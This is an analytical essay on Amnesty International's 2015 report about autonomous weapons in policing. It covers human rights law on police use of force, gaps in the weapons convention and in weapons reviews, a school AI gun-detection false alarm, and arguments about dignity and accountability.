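# Amnesty International's 2015 report on autonomous weapons, policing and human rights

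## What does the report say, and why did it turn to policing?

Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Five Key Human Rights Issues for Consideration* (2015, index number ACT 30/1401/2015) is a short report on weapons that could choose and attack people without effective human control. Most earlier writing on these weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", dealt with war, but Amnesty asked what would happen if police used them. It concluded that police could not use them lawfully, even if the weapons were designed not to kill, and that states should ban all such weapons before they come into use.

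Amnesty released the report in Geneva, at a meeting of experts that ran from 13 to 17 April 2015. The meeting was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Ninety countries sent representatives, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), a record of the week by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Amnesty belongs to that coalition, which brought 50 campaigners. Rasha Abdul Rahim, who followed the talks for Amnesty, explained the choice of subject in the press release, *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk*. She said governments had begun to take the military questions seriously, but the likelihood of police use was "still being widely overlooked".

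### Two bodies of law

The case for treating police separately rests on when two bodies of international law apply. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, applies only in armed conflict. International human rights law applies in both peace and war, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *IHL and human rights law*. A police operation outside armed conflict therefore falls under human rights law alone.

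The two bodies of law set different rules for using force. A soldier may attack enemy combatants but must distinguish them from civilians, and must not launch an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A police officer has no such enemy and may use force only when nothing milder will work, and then only as much as the situation requires. *Shaking the Foundations*, a May 2014 Human Rights Watch study, points out that even terms the two share can differ in meaning. "Proportionality" in war means weighing harm to bystanders against military gain, while in policing it limits the force an officer may use against the person who poses the threat.

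So a machine that passed the military test might still fail the police one. Christof Heyns, a lawyer, was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings at the time. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) wrote that a weapon set only to return fire might comply with the law of war on a traditional battlefield. The law requires a police officer under fire to consider more, such as whether taking cover and talking would end the danger.

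Human rights law still applies during war, including the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life, though humanitarian law then generally determines which killings count as arbitrary. Amnesty International relied on this overlap, and on the facts that governments often give soldiers police work, such as controlling crowds, and that weapons made for war are also used outside it. A rule that covered only "military" weapons on "military" tasks would be hard to apply to a soldier policing a demonstration.

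### A definition without the word "lethal"

Amnesty defined autonomous weapons as those that can select targets and trigger an attack "without effective or meaningful human control that can ensure the lawful use of force". "Meaningful human control", a phrase that came from the non-governmental organisation Article 36, roughly means enough human judgement over each use of force to keep it lawful. Amnesty acknowledged in a footnote that the phrase has no agreed legal definition.

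Diplomats at the April meeting were divided on the phrase. Wareham counted 18 states that showed interest in it during the opening debate. France found it too vague, India said its doubts had deepened since the year before, and the United States preferred to speak of human judgement, from development through to use. The campaign saw requiring human control as equivalent to banning weapons that operate without it.

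Under the more common definition, which Heyns used in 2013 and which both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch had endorsed, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition describes only what the machine does, whereas Amnesty's also requires a judgement about the people overseeing it. A weapon whose supervisor has only a fraction of a second to cancel an attack is autonomous on Amnesty's definition, because control of that kind cannot ensure anything. Heyns reached the same result with an extra step, arguing that a supervisor with no real power to override is in practice out of the loop.

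Amnesty still has to show that an autonomous weapon could not apply the law correctly by itself, because its definition says only that human control is missing. It is fair to worry that the definition partly assumes the conclusion, since a weapon without control "that can ensure the lawful use of force" sounds unlawful from the start.

Amnesty also departed from earlier usage by dropping the word "lethal". The CCW talks concerned "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and Heyns had written in 2013 of "lethal autonomous robotics". Amnesty preferred "autonomous weapons systems" because the weapons could have lethal or less-lethal effects, and because states could use them in war or in policing. Less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas, rubber and plastic bullets, and electric-shock darts, are meant to disperse or incapacitate people. They are ordinary police equipment, so a debate limited to lethal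 machines would leave out most of what a police force might buy.

There are two reasons to think the wording matters. First, less-lethal weapons sometimes kill. In a later report, which the United Nations issued in August 2014, Heyns collected accounts of deaths and injuries among protesters and bystanders, and noted that tear gas can build up in a closed space or set off a stampede. Second, human rights law requires the minimum force in each case, so firing a shock dart at someone who would have walked away if asked is a violation even if the person recovers within minutes. Heyns worried that officers might treat the label "less lethal" as permission and stop asking whether they needed force at all. In a footnote he took back his own earlier terminology, because the word "lethal" "unduly restricts the discussion". He raised the point again in person at the April 2015 meeting.

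### The gap in the weapons convention

Amnesty's first issue is the forum for debating autonomous weapons. In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to discuss them "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention", and the treaty became the main place where governments did so. Amnesty welcomed this but pointed out that Article 1(2) excludes riots, scattered violence that falls short of armed conflict, and other "internal disturbances and tensions". The treaty would therefore not cover a drone that fired tear gas at a crowd during a riot.

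The exclusion dates from a review conference in December 2001, where states amended the convention to extend it and its existing protocols to civil wars but not to riots. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Reported at Second CCW Review Conference* (2002) listed the extension to civil wars as one of the meeting's two major decisions. The amendment entered into force on 18 May 2004, according to the treaty record, *Amendment to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (2001).

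Amnesty reads Article 1(2) correctly but does not discuss the article's seventh paragraph, which provides that protocols adopted after 1 January 2002 may apply, exclude or modify the scope set out in the earlier paragraphs. This appears to leave room for a new protocol on autonomous weapons that also covers police use, so the obstacle is more political than legal. The CCW works by consensus, so every participating state would have to accept a rule about its own police in a treaty made for war. In 2015 there was little sign that they would. Croatia, Egypt, the Holy See, Mexico, Sierra Leone and South Africa had raised human rights law in the earlier talks, but according to Amnesty, many states assumed that the subject was military weapons only.

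Amnesty proposed an informal working group on human rights within the CCW, although it had just called the CCW's scope too narrow. It chose the CCW because arms control diplomats were already meeting there, mostly without human rights specialists, to argue about what "autonomous" and "meaningful human control" mean. Heyns (2014), in a second *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, had warned that a lasting solution was less likely if either the disarmament bodies or the human rights bodies handled the matter alone.

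A working group could have brought the two sets of people together, but it would have had much more trouble producing a rule for police, because it would have reported to a body whose mandate was tied to the convention's purposes. In the August 2014 United Nations report, Heyns had suggested a better-placed expert group under the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to examine less-lethal and unmanned weapons in policing and private security. The convention's scope would not have limited that group. Amnesty cited the report but left this proposal out of its own recommendations, asking instead that the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body, stay engaged alongside the CCW.

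Others at the April meeting shared the concern about scope. Wareham recorded Ireland's view that the issue went beyond humanitarian law and also belonged in human rights forums. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, asked that uses outside war be discussed before they became loopholes. China asked whether the CCW was the only place for the debate.

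### What Amnesty inherited and what it added

Governments first discussed fully autonomous weapons internationally at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. They were responding to Heyns's first report on the weapons, which was mostly about war. In four short paragraphs on their use outside armed conflict, Heyns warned that states could turn the weapons on demonstrators and that the stricter demands of human rights law would be hard for them to meet. He asked for national moratoria until states had agreed an international framework, but not for a ban. He thought it foreseeable that the weapons could comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers.

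His April 2014 report was mainly a study of police powers, based on the use-of-force laws of 146 countries. It ended with a brief section on autonomous weapons and a request that the Council "remain seized" of the issue. Amnesty later repeated that request word for word.

*Shaking the Foundations* followed on 12 May 2014, the eve of the first CCW meeting on the subject. Human Rights Watch wrote it with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2014) called it the first report to assess in detail the risks of these weapons in law enforcement. The claim seems fair, given how little Heyns had written on the point by then. The 26-page study asks first whether the weapons would kill people unlawfully, then whether victims could obtain a remedy, and finally whether killing by machine is compatible with human dignity. Amnesty's report doesn't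 use this three-part structure, but it shares much of the reasoning. The study focuses on killing and mentions non-lethal weapons mainly as something police should have available before they resort to firearms.

Amnesty took its own position less than three weeks later. In a four-page statement to the Human Rights Council dated 30 May 2014, Amnesty International (2014) called for a prohibition and a moratorium, both covering less-lethal systems, and for national policies. It explained in a footnote that it had chosen the term "autonomous weapons systems" to cover both lethal and less-lethal systems. About three months later, Heyns also reconsidered the word "lethal" in print. Amnesty's statement would have required states that wanted such weapons to prove "beyond reasonable doubt" that specific uses could be lawful, a higher standard than in the 2015 report, where they need only demonstrate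 it.

Heyns's report followed in August 2014 and was the closest forerunner of Amnesty's. It described products already on offer to police and security firms, including a South African riot-control drone called Skunk and the ShadowHawk, an American drone that could carry a shotgun, grenade launchers or a long-range Taser. Heyns asked whether police could lawfully use autonomous weapons at all. He also raised dignity as a concern, writing that sending unmanned systems against striking mine workers, even with less-lethal force, could easily look like "less than human treatment".

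Most of the report's reasoning was already in print by April 2015, and Amnesty quoted Heyns and Human Rights Watch freely. Its clearest addition was the argument from Article 1(2), which neither *Shaking the Foundations* nor Heyns's 2014 sections on autonomous weapons had made. Amnesty also compiled a table of seven weapons systems from four countries, partly from arms-fair brochures, and asked what kind of testing police weapons should undergo. It linked the question of less-lethal weapons, which Heyns had explored without reaching a conclusion, to a demand for a treaty.

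### The five issues and the demands

Amnesty grouped its concerns under five headings:

1. The CCW does not cover situations outside armed conflict, so its talks cannot be the only ones.
2. Autonomous weapons will not be able to comply with human rights law and the international standards on police use of force.
3. Semi-autonomous weapons, in which a person still controls targeting and firing, already strain human rights law.
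4. If states do not ban autonomous weapons, independent experts must review them.
5. Autonomous weapons will erode accountability for unlawful force.

Amnesty International's main recommendation is a pre-emptive ban, adopted before the weapons are in general use, on the development, transfer, deployment and use of both lethal and less-lethal autonomous systems. Failing that, it wanted states to adopt a moratorium on the same activities. The report's closing list slightly overstates Heyns's position by crediting him with a call for a moratorium on both kinds of weapon, as his 2013 text asked for one on lethal systems only. Amnesty also urged governments to send human rights experts to the talks and to write national policies on autonomous weapons, including less-lethal ones, that take account of their human rights obligations.

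Along with these demands, Amnesty adapted a rule from Heyns that puts the burden of proof on any state that wants such a weapon. The state must first show that each specific use can be fully lawful. This rule fits a moratorium better than a ban, because it implies that some uses might be lawful, while Amnesty argues in its second issue that none could be.

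## Could a machine meet the rules on police use of force?

Amnesty's central claim, the second issue in its report, is that no autonomous weapon could meet the international standards on police use of force. Two UN documents set out those standards. The General Assembly adopted the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials in 1979, and a UN congress on crime prevention adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials in 1990. Neither is a treaty, but Amnesty argues that at least Article 3 of the Code and Principle 9 reflect law that already binds states.

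### The legal test

Police use of force needs a legal basis, which means it must serve an aim that the law recognises, such as making an arrest. It must also be necessary. Article 3 of the Code permits force only where it is "strictly necessary and to the extent required for the performance of their duty". Even necessary force must be proportionate. If shooting is the only way to stop a fleeing shoplifter, the officer must let the thief go.

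Amnesty relies on three of the Basic Principles for the detail:

- Principle 4 requires officers to try non-violent means first, as far as possible. Amnesty reads into it a duty of graduated response, under which an officer picks the least harmful option that is likely to work.
- Principle 9 restricts firearms to defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury and to a few similarly grave situations, and only when less extreme means are not enough. Officers may shoot to kill only when they cannot otherwise protect life.
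- Principle 20 tells governments to train officers in persuasion, negotiation and mediation, and in how crowds behave.

Principle 20 covers training and sets no condition for any particular use of force. Amnesty treats it as evidence that the rules assume a human officer, and calls the abilities listed in the principle "inherently human skills which cannot be automated or roboticized".

Amnesty uses these rules to list what a machine would have to do. It would need to judge how imminent a threat was, identify who posed it, decide whether stopping it required force, and find and try other means. It would also need several ways of communicating, a range of equipment and some backup. Police must also choose a suitable time and place to act, get medical help for anyone they injure, and tell the injured person's relatives.

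### A drone and a man with a knife

A hypothetical case shows which of these tasks are hard. A police force has a drone that can fire electric-shock darts without human approval. A shopkeeper reports a man with a kitchen knife in a car park. The drone is programmed to give two spoken warnings and then fire at anyone holding a blade within five metres of another person.

Principle 9 covers firearms, so it does not apply directly to the darts, but Article 3 and Principle 4 do. If the drone carried a shotgun, Principle 9's higher threshold would apply as well. Heyns wrote in 2014 that any use of a firearm against a person should count as potentially lethal.

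Spotting the knife is the easiest part of judging the threat. The man may be a cook on a cigarette break, or may have just taken the knife from an attacker. Distance is also a poor guide to whether a threat is imminent. A man four metres from a passer-by with the blade against his own wrist is mainly a danger to himself, and a shock might drive the knife in. A man running at a child from twenty metres away is already a threat, but the five-metre rule makes the drone wait.

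An officer might talk to him, keep back, clear the car park or send for his sister. The drone can only give its two warnings, and a man who is deaf, drunk or doesn't speak the language will appear to ignore them. If he surrenders, he may lower the knife without letting go, or step forward to lay it down, which could bring him inside the five metres. Once the darts hit him he falls, perhaps onto the knife. The drone can call an ambulance but cannot put pressure on a wound.

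Medical aid is the easiest requirement for someone defending the drone to deal with, because the duty falls on the police as a whole and they could send paramedics along. The same goes for backup and for telling relatives. Amnesty's list mixes duties of this kind, which an organisation can meet in other ways, with judgements that have to be right at the moment of firing. Even a crude rule will sometimes produce a lawful result, for instance when the man lunges at somebody and only a shock would stop him.

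Better software could replace the five-metre rule with an assessment of the whole scene, but it would still be unclear who had decided that force was necessary. Article 3 is addressed to law enforcement officials, and a drone is not one. The official who launched the drone did so ten minutes earlier, before anyone could know whether the man would surrender. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a legal briefing on these weapons, describes a duty to "individuate" force, which roughly means justifying its use against this person in these circumstances. It finds that human rights law leaves some room for autonomous weapons, though extremely little. That position seems easier to defend than Amnesty's view that compliance is "not possible".

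### Not yet, never, or not even then

Amnesty mixes three claims that need different evidence. The first is that machines cannot make these judgements yet and suitable programming is "extremely unlikely" in the foreseeable future. The second is that machines never could, because no one could program a robot to persuade and de-escalate to the required standard. The third is that life-and-death decisions "must never be delegated" to such weapons, and that ethical and legal objections would remain even if engineers solved every technical problem.

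If machines only fall short today, a moratorium with regular reviews would be enough, and states would have to lift it once the machines improved. A permanent ban would need to rest either on the claim that machines can never meet the rules, an engineering forecast that nobody can prove, or on the moral claim, which does not depend on engineering. Amnesty spends most of its pages on the technical claims, but its expert evidence for them is thin. It cites an open letter from October 2013 in which computing experts from 37 countries said there was no "clear scientific evidence" that robot weapons could do the job. That lack of evidence supports caution, but it does not show that the job is impossible.

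Amnesty's definition doesn't quite settle the question in advance, since good enough software might behave lawfully without human control. But the manufacturer of such a weapon could argue that the people who designed, tested and set limits on it had supplied the control "that can ensure the lawful use of force". The weapon would then not be autonomous, and the ban would not cover it. Amnesty could answer that people must control each use of force as it happens, but then it would be requiring a human from the start, regardless of what machines can do.

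Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, largely corrects this. It defines the weapons as systems that detect a target and apply force "based on sensor inputs, rather than an immediate human command". Anyone can check whether a weapon fits that definition, and Amnesty then has to argue separately that the weapon is unlawful.

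Amnesty presents a dilemma. A weapon with pre-programmed responses cannot keep reassessing a situation, as an officer must, but a weapon that adapts to subtle changes in behaviour becomes unpredictable and so escapes meaningful human control. The first point is a good objection to the five-metre rule. The second is weaker, because officers adapt too, and no commander can predict exactly what each of them will do. A machine might act lawfully in nearly all of many thousands of trials even though its engineers could not predict its next response. To reject that machine, Amnesty has to argue that the law requires human judgement as well as good results. It does argue that only a human being can make the decision to use force, citing the references in the UN standards to "police ethics" and service to the community. But the standards were drafted in 1979 and 1990, when every police officer was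 human, so their wording reflects that assumption and does not necessarily show that the drafters meant to forbid machines.

Amnesty also changed its proposed remedy in 2024. It now wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that nobody could use with meaningful human control, bans those that target people, and regulates the rest. Since police use weapons almost exclusively on people, the ban on targeting people would keep autonomous weapons out of policing even if machines could make the judgments that the rules on force require.

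### Reading people and spotting weapons

The 2015 report's claim that no one can automate persuasion has aged worst. AI systems now hold fluent spoken conversations in many languages and can describe what people in a video are doing. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which expands the 2014 study *Shaking the Foundations*, is more cautious than Amnesty was. It calls it "unlikely" that a weapon could ever interpret people as well as a person does, and sees "little prospect" at present of one that could defuse a standoff. Its argument that a machine without emotions could not predict the emotions of others is weak, because prediction requires evidence of how people behave, which a machine can have without sharing their feelings.

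Human Rights Watch makes a better argument, which is that someone facing an armed machine may not know how to behave, and the machine may mistake signs of fear for a threat. A chatbot's success in ordinary conversation is poor evidence that a machine could read people correctly in this situation, because people chatting with it are not being threatened with a weapon.

Amnesty overstated its case when it wrote that people would be unable to signal surrender to a robot. Asaro (2016), a philosopher of technology, accepted in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* that designers might build a system that recognises raised hands. But he thought the subtler parts of the legal guidelines on force would be much harder to implement, and he called on researchers in human-robot interaction to stop designing robots that use violent force against people.

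Recognising a weapon should be easier than reading intent, and some American schools already use AI to do it. On 20 October 2025 an Omnilert system that searches camera footage for guns flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 pm, and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had missed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

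According to the students' lawsuit, eight officers then ran towards Allen and three friends, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, since "that would have been a real problem".

According to the lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the bag alone had not caused the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that the software had also reacted to the student's hand movement, including its position and angle. The mistake was therefore partly about posture, and judging posture is closer to what Amnesty had in mind than telling two objects apart.

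The students also allege that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false. The inspector general's figures do not quite show that, as Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?*. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects its software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that went on to the schools required a call to the police, but some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. If the two figures describe the same set of flags, fewer than one initial flag in 2,500 required a call to the police.

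Much of this follows from how rare guns are. Almost no images from thousands of school cameras show one, so even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Those are tolerable when people review them, but a weapon that fired on the software's first flag would have no human reviewer. Its owners could set a higher threshold for firing, but then it would miss more real guns. Omnilert already faces a lawsuit alleging that it failed to detect the handgun in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, though no court has yet upheld the claim.

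Human involvement did not protect the Kenwood students, though. Trained reviewers corrected the software within two minutes, but other people then acted on the cancelled alert. The inspector general attributed this partly to design, because a user who enlarged the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers say they want a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

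### Protests and unequal errors

The rules would be harder for a machine to follow in a crowd than with a single suspect. Amnesty gave protest only a short passage in 2015, while Human Rights Watch devoted a chapter to it ten years later. Peaceful protesters may push and shove, cover their faces, or carry helmets and mock weapons to make a point. Violent and peaceful people stand side by side, and police must not treat the peaceful ones as violent because of those around them. A camera may show two people fighting without showing which of them is acting in self-defence. Human Rights Watch adds that the weapons could deter people from protesting even if they never fired, and this would apply to accurate weapons too.

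The argument about discrimination has changed more. In 2015 Amnesty was mainly worried about where police would send the weapons, which it expected to be poor neighbourhoods where people already distrusted the police. By 2024 it was also worried about how the weapons would pick targets, since many police forces hold large biometric databases that could be connected to them. Human Rights Watch cites tests of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%, while for darker-skinned women it was above 20% in one program and above 34% in the other two. Those programs are several generations old, so the figures show that such gaps can arise but don't show how large they are today.

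The same issue came up at Kenwood. Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete. Software can make more mistakes about one group than another without using race as an input, so settling the question would require comparing error rates between groups.

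### Would a human officer do better?

Supporters of police robots can point to the record of human officers. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which 40–50% of incidents where American police used force left a civilian injured, and an estimate of more than 70,000 people injured a year. These figures include injuries from lawful force, so they can't be compared directly with a machine's error rate, but on this evidence the human standard does not seem very high. *Robocops to the Rescue?* (Hamilton and Shackelford, 2025) argues that robots could reduce misconduct by reducing face-to-face encounters between police and the public.

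The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller complains more generally that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human who sees accurately, reasons well and never panics. Heller is writing about war, and expects the weapons eventually to follow the law of war better than soldiers ever have. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply by critics of the weapons, shares the aim of restraint in war but disagrees substantially about the weapons' benefits and dangers. Heller's complaint about idealised humans also applies to policing, but his forecast does not carry over directly because the rules on policing demand more.

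A robot also has no life to protect. Officers often shoot because they believe someone is about to shoot or stab them, whereas a robot can wait. An essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva made this point about remote-controlled robots, whose operators are away from the scene and so feel no pressure to shoot first. But a police force gets the same benefit when an officer controls the robot from a van, so this is a reason to keep officers at a distance rather than to make the robot autonomous. The essay also warned that police might still use robots to kill when the robots could have delivered tear gas instead.

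The case for autonomy itself has to rest on consistency. Software does not get angry or tired, and engineers can test it on thousands of scenarios before deployment. They can also correct a fault in every copy at once, although every copy has the fault until then. Human Rights Watch concedes that officers violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but replies that people can and do respect the rights of others, while many of the machines' defects are "intrinsic and immutable". That claim is too strong for recognition errors, because error rates change with each version.

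Amnesty's point that a robot cannot refuse an order seems a better reply. An officer ordered to attack a peaceful crowd may refuse, but a machine that passed every legal test under one government would apply whatever rules the next government loaded into it. *No Justice, No Robots* (2023) goes much further, urging roboticists to refuse all collaboration with the police. It objects to policing itself, so its argument would apply equally to a robot under full human control, which Amnesty's argument does not address.

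### Dignity

If a machine did pass every test, Amnesty's main remaining objection apart from accountability would be dignity. The 2015 report gives this only a few lines. It quotes Heyns on the concern that letting machines kill people "may denigrate the value of life itself", and cites Article 10 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But Article 10 protects "persons deprived of their liberty", meaning prisoners and other detainees, and the man in the car park is not a detainee when the drone fires. Amnesty also mentions the covenant's preamble, which derives all human rights from human dignity but sets no separate rule. The 2024 submission leaves out Article 10 and cites a much more fitting provision, Article 2 of the Code of Conduct, which requires officers to respect and protect human dignity.

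Human Rights Watch develops an argument that Amnesty only hinted at. It says dignity depends on how someone decides to use force, not only on the outcome, so the objection would stand even if the weapon never made a mistake. It argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, has no compassion to restrain it, and treats its target as a set of data points. Heyns (2017), in a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, objected to reducing people to "the 0's and 1's of the digital code". People can hold this view and still think well of the technology. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, accepts that the weapons may be able to follow the rules of war, but would still leave decisions that involve conflicting values to humans.

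Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, raises three objections to a ban based on dignity. First, dignity is a contested idea and hard to apply. Second, defenders of the dignity argument have not agreed on a property that belongs to all autonomous weapons and nothing else, and that always violates dignity. Third, an absolute ban is implausible if the weapons could sometimes serve a good cause.

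The second objection has some force. Lack of compassion doesn't set autonomous weapons apart, since a police sniper may also feel nothing, and neither does reliance on data, since a human commander may also choose targets from a database. But a defender of the ban can reject the part of Kahn's demand that requires the wrong to be unique to machines. If treating people as data is wrong, it is also wrong when humans do it, and that is no reason to permit machines to do it. The objection about good causes is harder to answer. If only an autonomous weapon could save a group of hostages, their dignity would count as well as the hostage-taker's. Kahn, a philosopher, prefers what he calls "Restrictionism", which treats dignity as a real concern about the weapons without banning them outright.

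An argument about the value of life is harder to apply to electric-shock darts, because they usually leave people alive. *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023) criticises the whole debate for a "killing paradigm" that treats every other harm as a lesser version of death, and suggests looking at goods such as freedom from domination. On that view, the man in the car park has a complaint even if the drone never fires, because he is in the power of something he cannot reason with. This is a better reason for including less-lethal weapons than the one Amnesty gave. His complaint would be weaker if the drone could listen to him and change what it does, but there would still be no person who had decided to fire and would have to answer for it.

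## Could advance checks or later prosecution make a ban unnecessary?

Governments that oppose a ban can point to two existing safeguards. Lawyers can review a weapon before anyone uses it, and courts can hold the people responsible to account if it harms someone unlawfully. Amnesty considers these safeguards in the fourth and fifth issues of its report and finds both inadequate.

### Weapons reviews

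Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can reject the weapon or attach conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist for its use.

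According to Amnesty International, a growing number of states argued at the UN talks that such reviews could keep autonomous weapons within the law of war without a ban. Israel, which has not joined the protocol, called reviews "the best instrument" for this purpose in 2016. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) describes them as critical for stopping unlawful weapons if states do them properly, but acknowledges that practice is limited and that no standard method exists. Reviews appeal partly because reviewers can treat a system that shoots down rockets differently from one that targets people.

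Amnesty replied that Article 36 does not explain how to conduct a review, that few states have formal procedures, that their standards differ, and that they often keep the results secret. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015) also found that the "vast majority" of states had no procedure. Buchan cites a 2019 figure of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews, although more than 170 have joined the protocol. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) reports that some states proposed an international review body during the drafting of the protocol, but the idea failed to win wide support, which leaves each state to judge its own weapons.

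States could fix some of this by setting up more reviews and publishing more about them. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes Britain's process and a 2015 forum where fourteen states compared their practice. But better military reviews would not cover the police. Amnesty gives the example of tear gas and expanding "dum-dum" bullets, which the law bars from armed conflict but sometimes allows in policing. Rejecting a tear-gas drone for the battlefield would therefore not settle whether police could use it in a riot. Buchan writes that a system under study for law enforcement needs an Article 36 review only once the state decides on a military use. If only police forces bought the car-park drone with electric-shock darts, it would never get an Article 36 review.

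Amnesty goes slightly too far in saying that any check against human rights law under Article 36 would apply only to military operations in armed conflict. Boulanin reports that Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom see value in considering human rights law in these reviews because soldiers sometimes do police work, for instance on peacekeeping missions. However, reviewers look at a weapon's normal or expected use, so they could easily miss a later transfer from the army to the police.

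A review also applies existing law. Buchan points out that Article 36 requires no ethical assessment, so a reviewer who shared the objection about dignity might still have to approve the weapon. A treaty ban would give that reviewer a clear rule to apply, so reviews and a ban are not really alternatives. Even the Lieber Institute article, which strongly supports reviews, accepts that they play a different role from international rules.

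### Testing police weapons

For police equipment, Amnesty relies on Principle 3 of the UN Basic Principles, under which states should "carefully" evaluate "non-lethal incapacitating weapons" to reduce the risk to "uninvolved persons". This is a weak basis for a review, because Amnesty acknowledges that the principle does not cover a robot with a pistol, and its stated purpose is to protect bystanders rather than the person the police are aiming at.

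Amnesty asks for much more if states do not adopt a ban. An independent expert body would test each weapon against human rights treaties and policing standards, under a procedure set out in law. Police would first have to define the operational need, and Amnesty doubts that they have any need that only an autonomous weapon could meet. For example, a force that wanted the car-park drone would have to explain why an officer could not approve each shot over a video link.

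Amnesty puts the burden of proof on the state. This matters because nobody can be sure in advance how a new weapon will behave around frightened people, and if critics had to prove it dangerous, police could use it in the meantime. But Amnesty does not say who would judge the proof, and the rule would achieve little if the government that wanted the weapon also decided whether the evidence was good enough.

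Amnesty also argues that police must keep evaluating a device after they adopt it, and that this requires meaningful human control. The need for evaluation does not imply a need for human control, because a police force can track how many people a device injures without approving each shot. If evaluation did require human control, no autonomous weapon could pass, and testing one would be pointless.

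The *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) fills much of the gap in Principle 3. It requires a legal review before police acquire a less-lethal weapon, with testing that is independent of the manufacturer and covers all reasonably likely uses. Under the guidance, states should authorise weapons that apply force autonomously only if they can ensure that the intended or ordinary use would be lawful. Human Rights Watch notes that the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has addressed autonomous weapons in both war and peace. The committee recommends that states not develop or operate them until they have established that their use respects the right to life. Both positions are close to Amnesty's burden of proof, and neither is a ban. The guidance is not a treaty and covers only less-lethal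 weapons.

### What AI does to a review

Machine learning makes reviews harder. A reviewer has to foresee a weapon's effects, but the Lieber Institute article explains that the performance of machine-learning systems can be unreliable and hard to evaluate. Manufacturers hold much of the test data, and contracts or trade secrets may stop them from sharing it. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". This seems too pessimistic about a weapon that has passed thousands of varied trials, though even those trials would be weak evidence of how it would perform in conditions they did not include.

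Software updates are another problem, because a weapon may soon be running different code from the version the lawyers approved. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, while Australia plans to continue reviews throughout an autonomous weapon's life. If someone tells the reviewers about a change to the distance at which the car-park drone fires, either approach should catch it.

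States now discuss these problems more openly. Government experts presented their national practices at a Geneva meeting in March 2025, the third in a series convened by Australia, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the CCW's expert group also discussed reviews in September 2026. Ukraine said that some parties to the protocol still lacked review procedures, while some states outside it had effective ones. It also wanted tests to include realistic simulations, whereas the United Kingdom would require simulations only "when necessary".

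The group was drafting elements of a possible agreement, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the CCW's review conference that November did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty. These discussions were about military weapons. There appears to be no comparable exchange on police equipment, so it is hard to tell how many police forces follow the UN guidance.

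### Who would answer for the harm?

If a dangerous weapon passes advance review, the remaining safeguard is accountability afterwards. Principle 22 of the Basic Principles requires an effective review process and independent authorities with the power to act. When police cause death or serious injury, they must promptly send those authorities a detailed report. Human rights law also requires states to investigate alleged violations, and failing to investigate a killing can itself violate the right to life. Victims have a right to a remedy, which can include compensation, rehabilitation, official acknowledgement and measures to prevent further violations.

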